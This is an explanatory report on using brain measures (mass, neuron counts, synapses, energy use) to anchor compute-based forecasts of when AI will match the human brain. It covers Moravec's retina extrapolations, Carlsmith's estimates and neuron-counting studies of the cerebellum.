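# Neuron Counts, Brain Mass and Synapses as Anchors for Compute-Based AI Forecasts

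## What a biological anchor is and what can be counted in a brain

A biological anchor is an estimate of how much computation artificial intelligence needs, based on a measured or estimated property of brains or of evolution. The human brain is the only system known to do everything a human can, so its size may roughly indicate how large a machine has to be to do the same. The research group Epoch AI calls the brain a "proof of concept" in this role.

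The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of computer arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Estimates of the brain's computation differ so widely that forecasters state the gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

To make a forecast of this kind, the forecaster estimates how much computation the brain performs, projects how much computation AI developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the year in which they can afford the amount implied by the brain estimate. The roboticist Moravec (1998) used hardware prices to make such a forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

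That was a rather good forecast of hardware. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain does. A single graphics chip, then on sale for about $10,000, already performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. But the software needed to give a machine human abilities did not exist, and in modern AI, producing the software takes far more computation than running it.

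### Running compute and training compute

Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a system, while training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Developers of modern AI start with an artificial neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. They train it by running it on a great many examples and correcting the parameters as they go, so training takes far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

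A forecaster can use a brain estimate to estimate either running compute or training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, mostly uses it for running compute. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.) Cotra assumes that the AI will run on roughly as many FLOP/s as a brain, with some adjustment, and then estimates the training compute from experience with earlier networks. Alternatively, a forecaster can add up the computation a brain performs as it grows to maturity and use the total as a guess at training compute. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10^24 FLOP.

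In both cases, an error in the brain figure causes an error in the forecast date. Cotra's main calculation magnifies the error, because a larger network needs more computation per training example and more examples.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Bio Anchors for lay readers, Karnofsky sets the forecast date at the point when AI companies can afford to train a sufficiently large model on the hardest human tasks. Training can become affordable as spending rises, chips get cheaper, and researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations. To put algorithms and hardware on one scale, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms.

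Even a perfect estimate of the brain's compute would leave much unresolved. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many a new one might take. The count shows that a certain number is enough, but not how many fewer would do. FLOP/s are also only one resource, and a machine with plenty of them can still lack the memory or data-transfer speed to use them. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends it as a way to set bounds on AI timelines.

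### Cells, connections and regions

A neuron is a brain cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it signals to other neurons. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage a little up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. That is why people often compare a synapse with a parameter of an artificial network, and Cotra treats the two as broadly analogous.

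Three brain regions matter in this report. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian forebrain. The pallium is the upper forebrain of vertebrates. In mammals it includes the cortex, while in birds most of it consists of clusters of cells, so birds have pallial neurons but no cortex in the mammalian sense. The cerebellum is at the back of the brain and, in humans, has about a tenth of the brain's mass and about four-fifths of its neurons.

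Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the cortex makes up 82% of the mass of the human brain but holds 19% of its neurons. A region's share of brain mass can therefore differ greatly from its share of neurons, because neuron density, the number of neurons per gram of tissue, varies between regions. It also varies between animals.

### Candidate measures

Brain mass is the easiest thing to measure, and among closely related animals it predicts cognitive ability fairly well. Herculano-Houzel cites an analysis by Deaner and colleagues in which absolute brain size predicted the cognitive abilities of non-human primates better than any measure of relative size. Mass is a poor predictor across more distantly related groups. The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain and the capuchin monkey a 52 g brain, yet the capuchin has a much richer repertoire of behaviour.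 Ranking animals by brain mass would also place elephants and whales above humans, because their brains are several times heavier.

One response was to correct for the size of the body. A plain ratio of brain to body will not do, since very small animals come out on top: *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* (2017) puts a shrew's brain at 10% of its weight and a man's at under 2%. The psychologist Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ) instead. It divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its body size, and in Jerison's usual version, with both masses in grams,

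EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

The expected brain mass for a 65 kg person is a little under 200 g, so a 1,500 g brain has a quotient between 7 and 8. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) gives quotients of around 3 for whales and dolphins and 1.3 for the African elephant. The quotient is based on the idea that a large body takes a lot of brain to run, and only the surplus is available for thinking.

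That reasoning may be partly right, but EQ is a poor unit of computation because it is a ratio that discards the brain's absolute size. An African elephant has about the same EQ as a squirrel, so an analyst who scaled FLOP/s by EQ would assign them about the same computing power. EQ also changes with body weight even when the brain stays the same. It is meant for species averages, but by the same formula, a person who went from 65 to 95 kg would lose more than a fifth of their EQ. Herculano-Houzel points out that if surplus brain is what matters, the surplus in a large brain should contain more neurons than the surplus in a small brain with the same EQ. Gorillas outrank capuchins in cognitive performance despite having much lower EQs.

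The result also depends on which species set the baseline. The human brain is 7 to 8 times as large as expected for a mammal of our body size, but a little over 3 times as large as expected from monkeys and apes. Compared with a sample of primates assembled by Herculano-Houzel's group, it was within 10% of its expected size. The group suggested that great apes, especially gorillas, are the exception because their bodies are unusually large for their brains.

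More recent work has also found a fault in the shape of the baseline. Jerison's formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024) found that the relation in mammals is actually curved, which helps to explain why large animals get quotients that are too low. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025) extended the test to 4,679 species, including insects and fish, and describes the dependence on size as nearly universal. Some primatologists have abandoned the measure even for its original purpose. In *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient* (2021), van Schaik, Triki and colleagues offered a replacement for comparing primate cognition.

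Counting neurons avoids the problem of body size. The count can cover the whole brain or only the cortex. A review by Roth and Dicke, quoted by Herculano-Houzel, found that the number of cortical neurons, together with nerve conduction speed, correlates best with intelligence across species. This is far from settled, and *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calls the evidence for raw neuron counts ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. Results within species are mixed, with support from guppies bred for larger brains but not from laboratory mice.

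Synapses are closer to what a computer model of the brain would have to reproduce, since the signalling between neurons mostly happens there, but they are much harder to count. Energy use is easy to measure and can be used to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Carlsmith reports a calculation by Anders Sandberg that uses these two figures to get a ceiling of roughly 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The ceiling is useful for challenging very high estimates, but it is about seven orders of magnitude above the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough, so it does little to narrow the range of lower estimates.

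### Where the choice of measure matters

The choice between brain mass, neuron count and synapse count matters only when a forecaster uses one of them to estimate something unknown from something known. An engineer who somehow knew a human brain's computation directly would have no reason to prefer one measure to another. Forecasters make such estimates in three ways. The examples below use invented numbers.

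The compute needed to match a whole brain can be estimated by scaling up from a piece of brain tissue or from another animal's brain, but the result depends on what is used to scale. Suppose a program does the same job as a 1 g piece of tissue and runs on 10^9 FLOP/s. If the whole brain weighs 1,000 g, scaling by mass gives 10^12 FLOP/s. If the piece holds one million neurons and the brain 100 billion, scaling by neuron count multiplies the compute by 100,000 and gives 10^14 FLOP/s. The second estimate is 100 times the first only because the scaling measure changed. Scaling by mass assumes that every gram does about the same amount of computation, while scaling by neuron count assumes this of every neuron. Comparisons between species bear on these assumptions, which matter just as much when the starting point is a whole mouse brain.

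*Deciding which parts of the brain AI has to match.* Imagine a brain whose front part weighs 900 g and has 10 billion neurons, and whose back part weighs 100 g and has 90 billion. Suppose also that the back part only keeps the body balanced, which a program without a body can do without. A forecaster who works in grams can drop it and hardly notice, because the estimate falls by a tenth. For one who works in neurons, dropping it removes nine-tenths of the estimate, a full order of magnitude. Whether the back part really is dispensable is a question about what it does, and no count can answer it. (The thought behind the encephalization quotient, that some brain tissue merely serves the body, belongs here too, though a forecaster would need to know how much tissue that is.)

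*Converting a biological unit into FLOP/s.* Two analysts could agree that a brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and hence 10^14 synapses, but still reach different FLOP/s estimates. An analyst who allows 100 FLOP/s per neuron gets 10^13 FLOP/s. One who allows 10 FLOP/s per synapse gets 10^15, a hundred times more, because 10 FLOP/s per synapse is 10,000 per neuron. Similarly, uncertainty about the number of synapses contributes only one of the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range. The rest comes from uncertainty about how often synapses receive spikes and how many operations to count per spike.

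These are the approximate human figures for each measure:

| Measure | Human brain |
|---|---|
| Mass | 1,500 g |
| Encephalization quotient, against all mammals | 7 to 8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 20 watts |

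## The retina: Moravec's estimates by neuron count and by brain size

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is part of the brain and the classic example of scaling up from a small piece of tissue to the whole. Neuroscientists understand its circuits unusually well, and robot-vision programs do some of the same work, so a forecaster can estimate how much computation the retina does. Hans Moravec published two estimates for the whole brain based on the retina, the first of 10^13 operations per second and the second, ten years later, of 10^14. He used the same figure for the retina both times but changed how he compared the brain's size with the retina's.

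### A billion operations per second

Moravec first used a cruder method in the early 1970s, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second. But the same amount of switching can do a lot of useful work or very little, depending on how the circuit is arranged. In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, a piece of tissue whose function was known.

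In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass their signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The nerve has about a million fibres. On Moravec's account, each one reports on a single patch of the image, signalling either that brightness differs across the patch (an edge) or that it has changed (motion). Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. He also assumed that the retina processes ten images a second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. That gives

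10^6 fibres × 100 instructions per detection × 10 detections per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

(Moravec worked in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so his figure for the retina was 1,000 MIPS. An instruction is not quite the same thing as a FLOP, but the difference is small beside the others in this section.)

The inputs are uncertain enough that the retina figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even if the retina detected only edges and motion. Moravec acknowledged that people can still detect flicker at about 50 flashes a second, which suggests that some of the retina works faster than ten images a second. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred". The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989, assuming 100 additions per detection and 100 detections a second rather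 than ten, and got 10^10 additions a second.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec published the first extrapolation in *Mind Children* (1988). By his later account, he scaled up by neuron count, got 10^13 operations per second, and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. The physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990 and gave its timescale for robots with "human equivalence" as forty years. Penrose rejected the view that thinking is just computation, but said Moravec's case might not be unreasonable to someone who accepted that view. He still thought too little was known about what the parts of the brain do for the extrapolation to carry much weight.

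The arithmetic does not quite fit Moravec's description of it. *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of his next book (Moravec 1998), gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would give 10^12, whereas 10^13 requires a factor of 10,000. Moravec may have assumed more neurons in 1988, since Merkle quotes a range of 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, and the top of that range would be enough. It seems more likely that he compromised between neuron count and volume. On his figures the brain has 100,000 times the volume of the retina, and 10,000 is midway between 1,000 and 100,000 in orders of magnitude. Carlsmith quotes a remark from the 1988 book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so Moravec already had a reason not to rely on neuron count alone.

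In 1998 Moravec scaled by volume alone. He multiplied the retina's 10^9 operations per second by 100,000, the ratio of brain volume to retina volume, to get 10^14 operations per second, or 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. In the 2004 account, the target is a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

The two forecasts give nearly the same date, but this is weaker support than it looks. The second forecast required ten times the computation at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computation per dollar. The date hardly moved because, according to Moravec, the cost of computing had started to fall faster. If he had kept the old brain estimate and used the new price trend, he would have predicted an earlier date.

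Moravec offered chess as a check on the larger figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were about equally matched.

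But no independent evidence sets that fraction at a thirtieth. Scaling strictly by neuron count would have put the brain at 1 million MIPS, giving Deep Blue three times the computing power of Kasparov's entire brain. This counts against the lower estimate only if Kasparov needed as much computation as Deep Blue to play equally well, and he plainly did not choose his moves by examining 200 million positions a second.

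Scaling by volume also implies that the average brain neuron does a hundred times the work of a retinal one. Moravec's estimates come to about 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina and about 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. He used the higher figure to rate small animals, matching a 100-MIPS robot with a housefly that has 100,000 neurons. Applying the same conversion to the retina would give 10^11 instructions per second, a hundred times the estimate he started from. At least one of these conversions must be wrong for tissue with small neurons.

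### Moravec and Sandberg on mass and neurons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal as Moravec's 1998 paper, questioned using hardware estimates to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Many AI researchers thought that a lack of knowledge held their programs back, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster machines to fix that. Moravec replied that computer power set the pace of AI progress at the time.

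Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, objected to the brain estimate itself. The retina is highly optimised and rather uniform, so it may be a poor sample of the brain. It also has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between cells, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Sandberg thought the volumes could not be compared at all, because the two tissues differ in structure and constraints, so he compared neuron counts instead. With 10^11 to 10^12 neurons in the brain and 10^8 in the retina, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

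Sandberg then wrote that Moravec's estimate of 10^14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying 10^9 by Sandberg's neuron ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13, which would make Moravec's estimate one or two orders of magnitude too large. This looks like a slip, although Sandberg may have had other reasons to think the figure low. A separate rough estimate in the same comment, based on signals passing between small groups of cortical neurons, was 10^16.

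Moravec conceded that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with. But he defended scaling by volume or mass, which he treated as interchangeable because tissue is mostly water. He argued that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution could produce either. Evolution should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume, and there is no particular reason for it to maximize computation per neuron. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

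This is a reasonable argument against treating all neurons as equal, but it gives less support for treating all volumes as equal. That would require evolution to have had roughly the same freedom everywhere, and the retina has to be thin and transparent enough to let light through. Moravec admitted that this could bias his estimate of 10^14 in either direction. The estimate is too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, which it may have done because vision matters so much and space is so tight. But evolution may also have found better designs in the rest of the brain, where light does not have to get through, and that would make the estimate too low. The argument also supports scaling by energy as much as by volume, because if evolution economises on metabolism, a forecaster might as well use energy directly.

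Carlsmith adds some differences that neither measure captures. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its cells have fewer connections, and signals mostly run one way through it, with little feedback. The first difference seems especially important for forecasting AI, since a machine that matched the brain would have to learn. Still, it is not obvious that these differences make a gram of brain, or a neuron, take more compute to imitate. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

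### Scaling factors and the weight of the retina

Carlsmith worked out how much larger the brain is than the retina on five measures. The last column of this table multiplies Moravec's 10^9 operations per second by each factor.

| Measure | Brain divided by retina | Main source of the range | Whole-brain estimate, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | Weight of the retina | 4×10^12 to 10^14 |
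| Volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | Size of the retina | 4×10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | Whether to count light-sensitive cells | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | Number of synapses in the brain | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | Single estimate | 4×10^12 |

The table's estimates span three orders of magnitude, from 10^12 to 10^15. Scaling by synapse count gives the highest estimates because the retina has so few synapses. Carlsmith uses a figure of about a billion, or ten per neuron, compared with at least a thousand per neuron in the whole brain. If the figure is right, it supports Moravec's view that a retinal neuron does less than a typical one. But Carlsmith could not trace the figure's source, and the brain's synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten.

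The range for mass has a simpler cause, a disagreement about how much a retina weighs. Moravec gave 0.02 g in 2008, which makes a 1,500 g brain 75,000 times as heavy, and he rounded this up to 100,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gave 0.4 g, which makes the brain 3,750 times as heavy. Their weights differ by a factor of 20 because they disagreed about the retina's dimensions, which an anatomist can measure directly.

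A rough check suggests that neither Moravec nor Sarpeshkar had the retina's area quite right. Moravec's 1998 description puts it at less than a square centimetre. Sarpeshkar's figure is based on an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 mm. A human eyeball is about 2.4 cm across, so a layer lining just the back half of the inside would cover around 8 square centimetres. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, its volume would be about 0.13 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be about 12,000 times as large. Scaling by volume would then give roughly 10^13 operations per second, about the same as Moravec's 1988 estimate.

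The weight of the retina matters for the dispute between Moravec and Sandberg. With Moravec's weight, scaling by mass gives nearly a hundred times as much computation as scaling by neurons. With Sarpeshkar's weight and the modern count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, the gap falls to a factor of about four. Most of the retina's 100 million neurons are light-sensitive cells, and leaving them out reduces the count to tens of millions. The neuron factor then rises towards 10,000, above the mass factor of 3,750, so scaling by neurons can give the larger estimate.

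Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from the same weight of 0.4 g, so energy use is not independent evidence for a low factor. If the retina weighed a twentieth as much, his method would give a twentieth of the power, and the energy factor would rise to about 80,000.

### How much the retina itself computes

All of these estimates start from 10^9 operations per second for the retina, and that figure is less certain than any of the scaling factors. Researchers have found that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash has not arrived, adapt to different light levels, and suppress its output while the eye jumps from one point to another. Moravec's calculation does not include these functions.

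Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict the spikes of real ganglion cells, then count the operations it uses. Carlsmith reports counts for two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, and the retina's own reliability limits that correlation to about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, which are a better guide to human cells, and their network captured about 80% of the explainable variation.

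Both networks take a lot of compute to run. Carlsmith estimated that the one for primate cells needs about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond time step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how the compute would grow with more cells and assumed one network per ganglion cell. On that assumption, a retina with a million ganglion cells needs 10^14 FLOP/s, which was Moravec's figure for the entire brain.

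The salamander network's designers calculated that it uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, but most of that goes to processing the image, which multiple cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, the model needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for the whole retina. A typical experiment records only 5 to 15 cells. If about ten cells share the network, the model needs 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell and 2×10^15 for the whole retina. Carlsmith used the lower figure but acknowledged having no clear way to choose the number of cells.

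Moravec allowed 1,000 operations per second for each ganglion cell, so the networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. This gap is far larger than the one between scaling by brain mass and scaling by neuron count. Scaling up the networks' compute by the factors in the table gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Some of the gap arises because Moravec wanted a program that did the retina's job, while the networks have to reproduce the output of particular cells. In a piece for the website Edge, Moravec wrote that his 10^14 figure assumed imitating the brain at the scale of edge detectors, each doing the work of a few hundred neurons, and that a finer-grained imitation might need much more computation. Doing the job is the more relevant standard for forecasting AI, since an AI system does not have to produce the same spikes as a brain.

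The networks may also be much larger than they need to be, even for predicting spikes, because their designers were aiming for accuracy and had little reason to limit compute. On the other hand, they tested the networks on a narrow range of small black-and-white images, and a model that worked in all conditions might need more compute. Carlsmith treats the results as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, and finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the compute required by 10,000 or more.

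A comparison with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, supports this doubt. EfficientNet-B2 takes colour images with about twenty times as many pixels as the salamander network's input, yet at ten images a second it uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. To classify a photograph, it very probably has to detect edges and also do much that the retina never does.

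## The human cerebellum: four-fifths of the neurons in a tenth of the mass

When Moravec scaled up from the retina in 1998, he used a figure of 100 billion neurons for the human brain. Textbooks gave the same figure, usually without a reference. Herculano-Houzel and the neuroscientist Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about it in 2007. Most thought the number was well established, but none could name the study it came from. Anatomists had counted neurons only in separate regions, and those counts put the total anywhere from about 75 to 125 billion. The counts consistently showed that most of the neurons were in the cerebellum.

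Neurologists have long associated the cerebellum with balance and coordination, which AI software running in a data centre has little need for. If forecasters can leave the cerebellum out, their estimate of the computation needed to match the brain falls by four-fifths if it is based on neuron count, but by only a tenth if it is based on mass.

### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

Neurons are packed so unevenly that counts from a few slices of brain can mislead. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Lent avoided this problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns the tissue into an even suspension before counting. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) applied it to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 who had died without cognitive impairment.

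They preserved each brain and cut it into the cerebral cortex (with the white matter beneath it), the cerebellum and the rest. They then ground up the pieces in detergent, which breaks cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so that any drop was a fair sample. A dye that binds to DNA made the nuclei glow under a microscope. The team counted the nuclei in a small known volume and used that count to calculate the total in the whole suspension. Since each cell has one nucleus, this total was also the number of cells.

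To count the neurons among these cells, they added an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in glia, the brain's supporting cells. They checked at least 500 nuclei per sample for the antibody and multiplied the total number of cells by the fraction that carried it. Each brain took four to six weeks.

The average was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The neurons per gram in this table are the team's neuron counts divided by its mass measurements.

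| Region | Mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram | Other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 1,233 g | 16.3 billion | 13 million | 60.8 billion |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 69.0 billion | 450 million | 16.0 billion |
| Rest of the brain | 118 g | 0.7 billion | 6 million | 7.7 billion |

A gram of cerebellum has about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. White matter, which is mostly fibres, accounts for some of the difference. The cerebellum still has 17 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex's grey matter alone, which weighs around 630 g.

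### How firm the 86 billion figure is

The 8.1 billion is the standard deviation, which measures how much the four brains differed from one another. Goriely (2024) calculated the margin of error on the average separately in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size gives a standard error of about 4 billion. With only four brains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, or about 13 billion, so the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

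Goriely found only one other count of whole human brains, which Lent's group had made with the same method. It covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gave an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling the count up in proportion to mass would bring it to 79 billion. But mass did not predict neuron number among the five. The lightest brain, at 1,014 g, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 g, had 63 billion. Goriely also considered age and unnoticed differences in laboratory procedure, found no satisfactory explanation, and concluded that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has.

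Lent, a senior author on the 2009 study, defended the figure in a reply in the same journal, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He stressed how hard post-mortem research on human brains is, but he too recommended using neuron counts cautiously.

Stereology, the main alternative method, gives higher numbers. Researchers systematically sample stained sections of tissue, count the cells in a known volume and scale the count up to the whole region. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reviews counts of this kind. A study of 19 men found 109 billion granule cells, a single type of neuron, in the cerebellum. Another, of 94 Danes, found that the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) averaged 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, with individuals ranging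 from 15 to 32 billion.

For men, that adds up to about 130 billion neurons, 50% more than Azevedo and colleagues found. The higher figure is hard to dismiss because *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) states that modern stereology is widely regarded as the gold standard.

This disagreement is tolerable for forecasters. The stereological total is about twice the bottom of Goriely's range, and the cerebellum's share of neurons hardly depends on the method. That share is 80% in counts from dissolved tissue and about 83% in stereological counts, so the four-fifths figure is better supported than the total of 86 billion.

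### Granule cells and Purkinje cells

Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are among the smallest in the brain. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum. It sends signals along a thin fibre that runs through the branches of many Purkinje cells, which are large, flat, densely branched neurons found only in the cerebellum. Each Purkinje cell receives input from granule cells at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 synapses. It also receives input from a single climbing fibre, which wraps around it and can make it fire strongly. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells that carry signals out of the cerebellum.

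By stereological counts, the cerebellum has about 28 million Purkinje cells, or one for every 3,900 granule cells. The NeuN antibody does not label Purkinje cells. They are very important to what the cerebellum does, but there are so few that leaving them out barely changes the total of 69 billion neurons.

Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* describes a 2007 experiment on ferrets in which researchers had severed the cerebrum from the rest of the brain. Normally, a puff of air to the eye makes certain Purkinje cells stop firing for a moment, and the animal blinks. The researchers trained individual Purkinje cells by electrically stimulating mossy fibres in place of a warning signal and climbing fibres in place of the puff. Constantin concludes that classical conditioning requires only Purkinje cells. This is a reason to doubt that all the cerebellum's neurons contribute equally,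 although Purkinje cells depend on granule cells for nearly all their input.

This arrangement explains why the cerebellum's share of the brain depends so much on what is measured. At four inputs each, the 69 billion granule cells have about 0.3 trillion input synapses, and at 200,000 each, the 28 million Purkinje cells have 5.6 trillion. The total is about 6% of the brain's synapses if the brain has 10^14, and under 1% if it has 10^15. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the cerebellum's less numerous cell types and relies heavily on rat data for Purkinje cells, which are much smaller in rats than in humans. If human Purkinje cells had five times as many inputs, the cerebellum's share of synapses could reach a little over a quarter, still far below its 80% share of neurons.

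Mass depends mostly on wiring, because a neuron's branches and fibres usually take up far more room than its cell body. A granule cell has very little of this wiring. The cerebellum also has fewer than one supporting cell for every four neurons, whereas the cortex and its white matter have nearly four for every neuron.

Neurons spend most of their energy pumping ions back across their membranes after spikes and synaptic signals, so a brain region's energy use depends mainly on how much signalling it does. The cerebellum's share of the brain's energy is probably close to its share of the mass. If it uses a tenth of the brain's 20 watts, each of its neurons uses about 0.03 billionths of a watt, while the average neuron elsewhere uses about 35 times as much.

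### The effect on a compute budget

Carlsmith lists the compute needed to simulate every neuron with models of varying detail. Eugene Izhikevich's fairly simple model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for all 86 billion neurons and 2×10^14 for the 17 billion outside the cerebellum. The older and more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain and 2×10^16 without the cerebellum. Leaving out the cerebellum cuts either estimate about fivefold, a much smaller change than the roughly 90-fold difference between the models.

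Using the same compute estimate for every neuron is most questionable when the estimate comes from a large cortical cell. Carlsmith discusses work by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one such cell, with more than a thousand inputs. Running the network takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, which gives 2×10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Four-fifths of that total is for granule cells, so the estimate assumes that a cell with four inputs is as hard to imitate as one with a thousand.

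The cerebellum accounts for a much smaller share of the brain's estimated compute when the estimate counts each neuron's inputs instead of only the number of neurons. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a simulated neuron uses 1 FLOP for each input it adds up and 10 FLOP to turn the sum into an output. A neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 FLOP per time step, and a granule cell, with four inputs, needs 14. At those rates, the granule cells together need about 1 trillion FLOP per step and the Purkinje cells nearly 6 trillion. If the whole brain has 10^14 synapses, the cerebellum accounts for about 7% of the total, so including or excluding it makes little difference to a forecast.

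This result depends on updating every synapse at every step. But Carlsmith's main estimates assume that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second on average, while the simulation has to check a thousand times a second whether each neuron fires. With the same FLOP per operation, the synapses then take 10^14 FLOP/s and the firing decisions nearly 9×10^14, and the cerebellum's share rises back above 70%. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, suggested that a simulation could accumulate inputs over many steps and work out the spikes afterwards, which would reduce the compute needed for firing decisions. So the compute saved by leaving out the cerebellum depends partly on how the simulation is programmed.

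Carlsmith does not take the fivefold reduction, and multiplies the compute per neuron by 10^11, roughly the count for the whole brain. This suits a study that looks for a sufficient amount of compute rather than the smallest, because the cerebellum may be contributing. If the cerebellum has only a few percent of the synapses, excluding it would barely change Carlsmith's separate estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for signals at synapses.

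When a forecaster scales up from another brain, the cerebellum often cancels out. Herculano-Houzel found that the cortex holds between 13% and 28% of the brain's neurons in 15 of 18 mammals studied, and that the number of neurons in the cerebellum rises along with the number in the cortex. The capybara has 1.6 billion neurons, of which 0.3 billion are in the cortex. The human brain has about 54 times as many on either count. For the capuchin monkey the factors are 23 for the whole brain and 15 for the cortex, which is still a much smaller gap than fivefold. (The elephant, whose cerebellum is exceptionally rich in neurons, is a different matter.)

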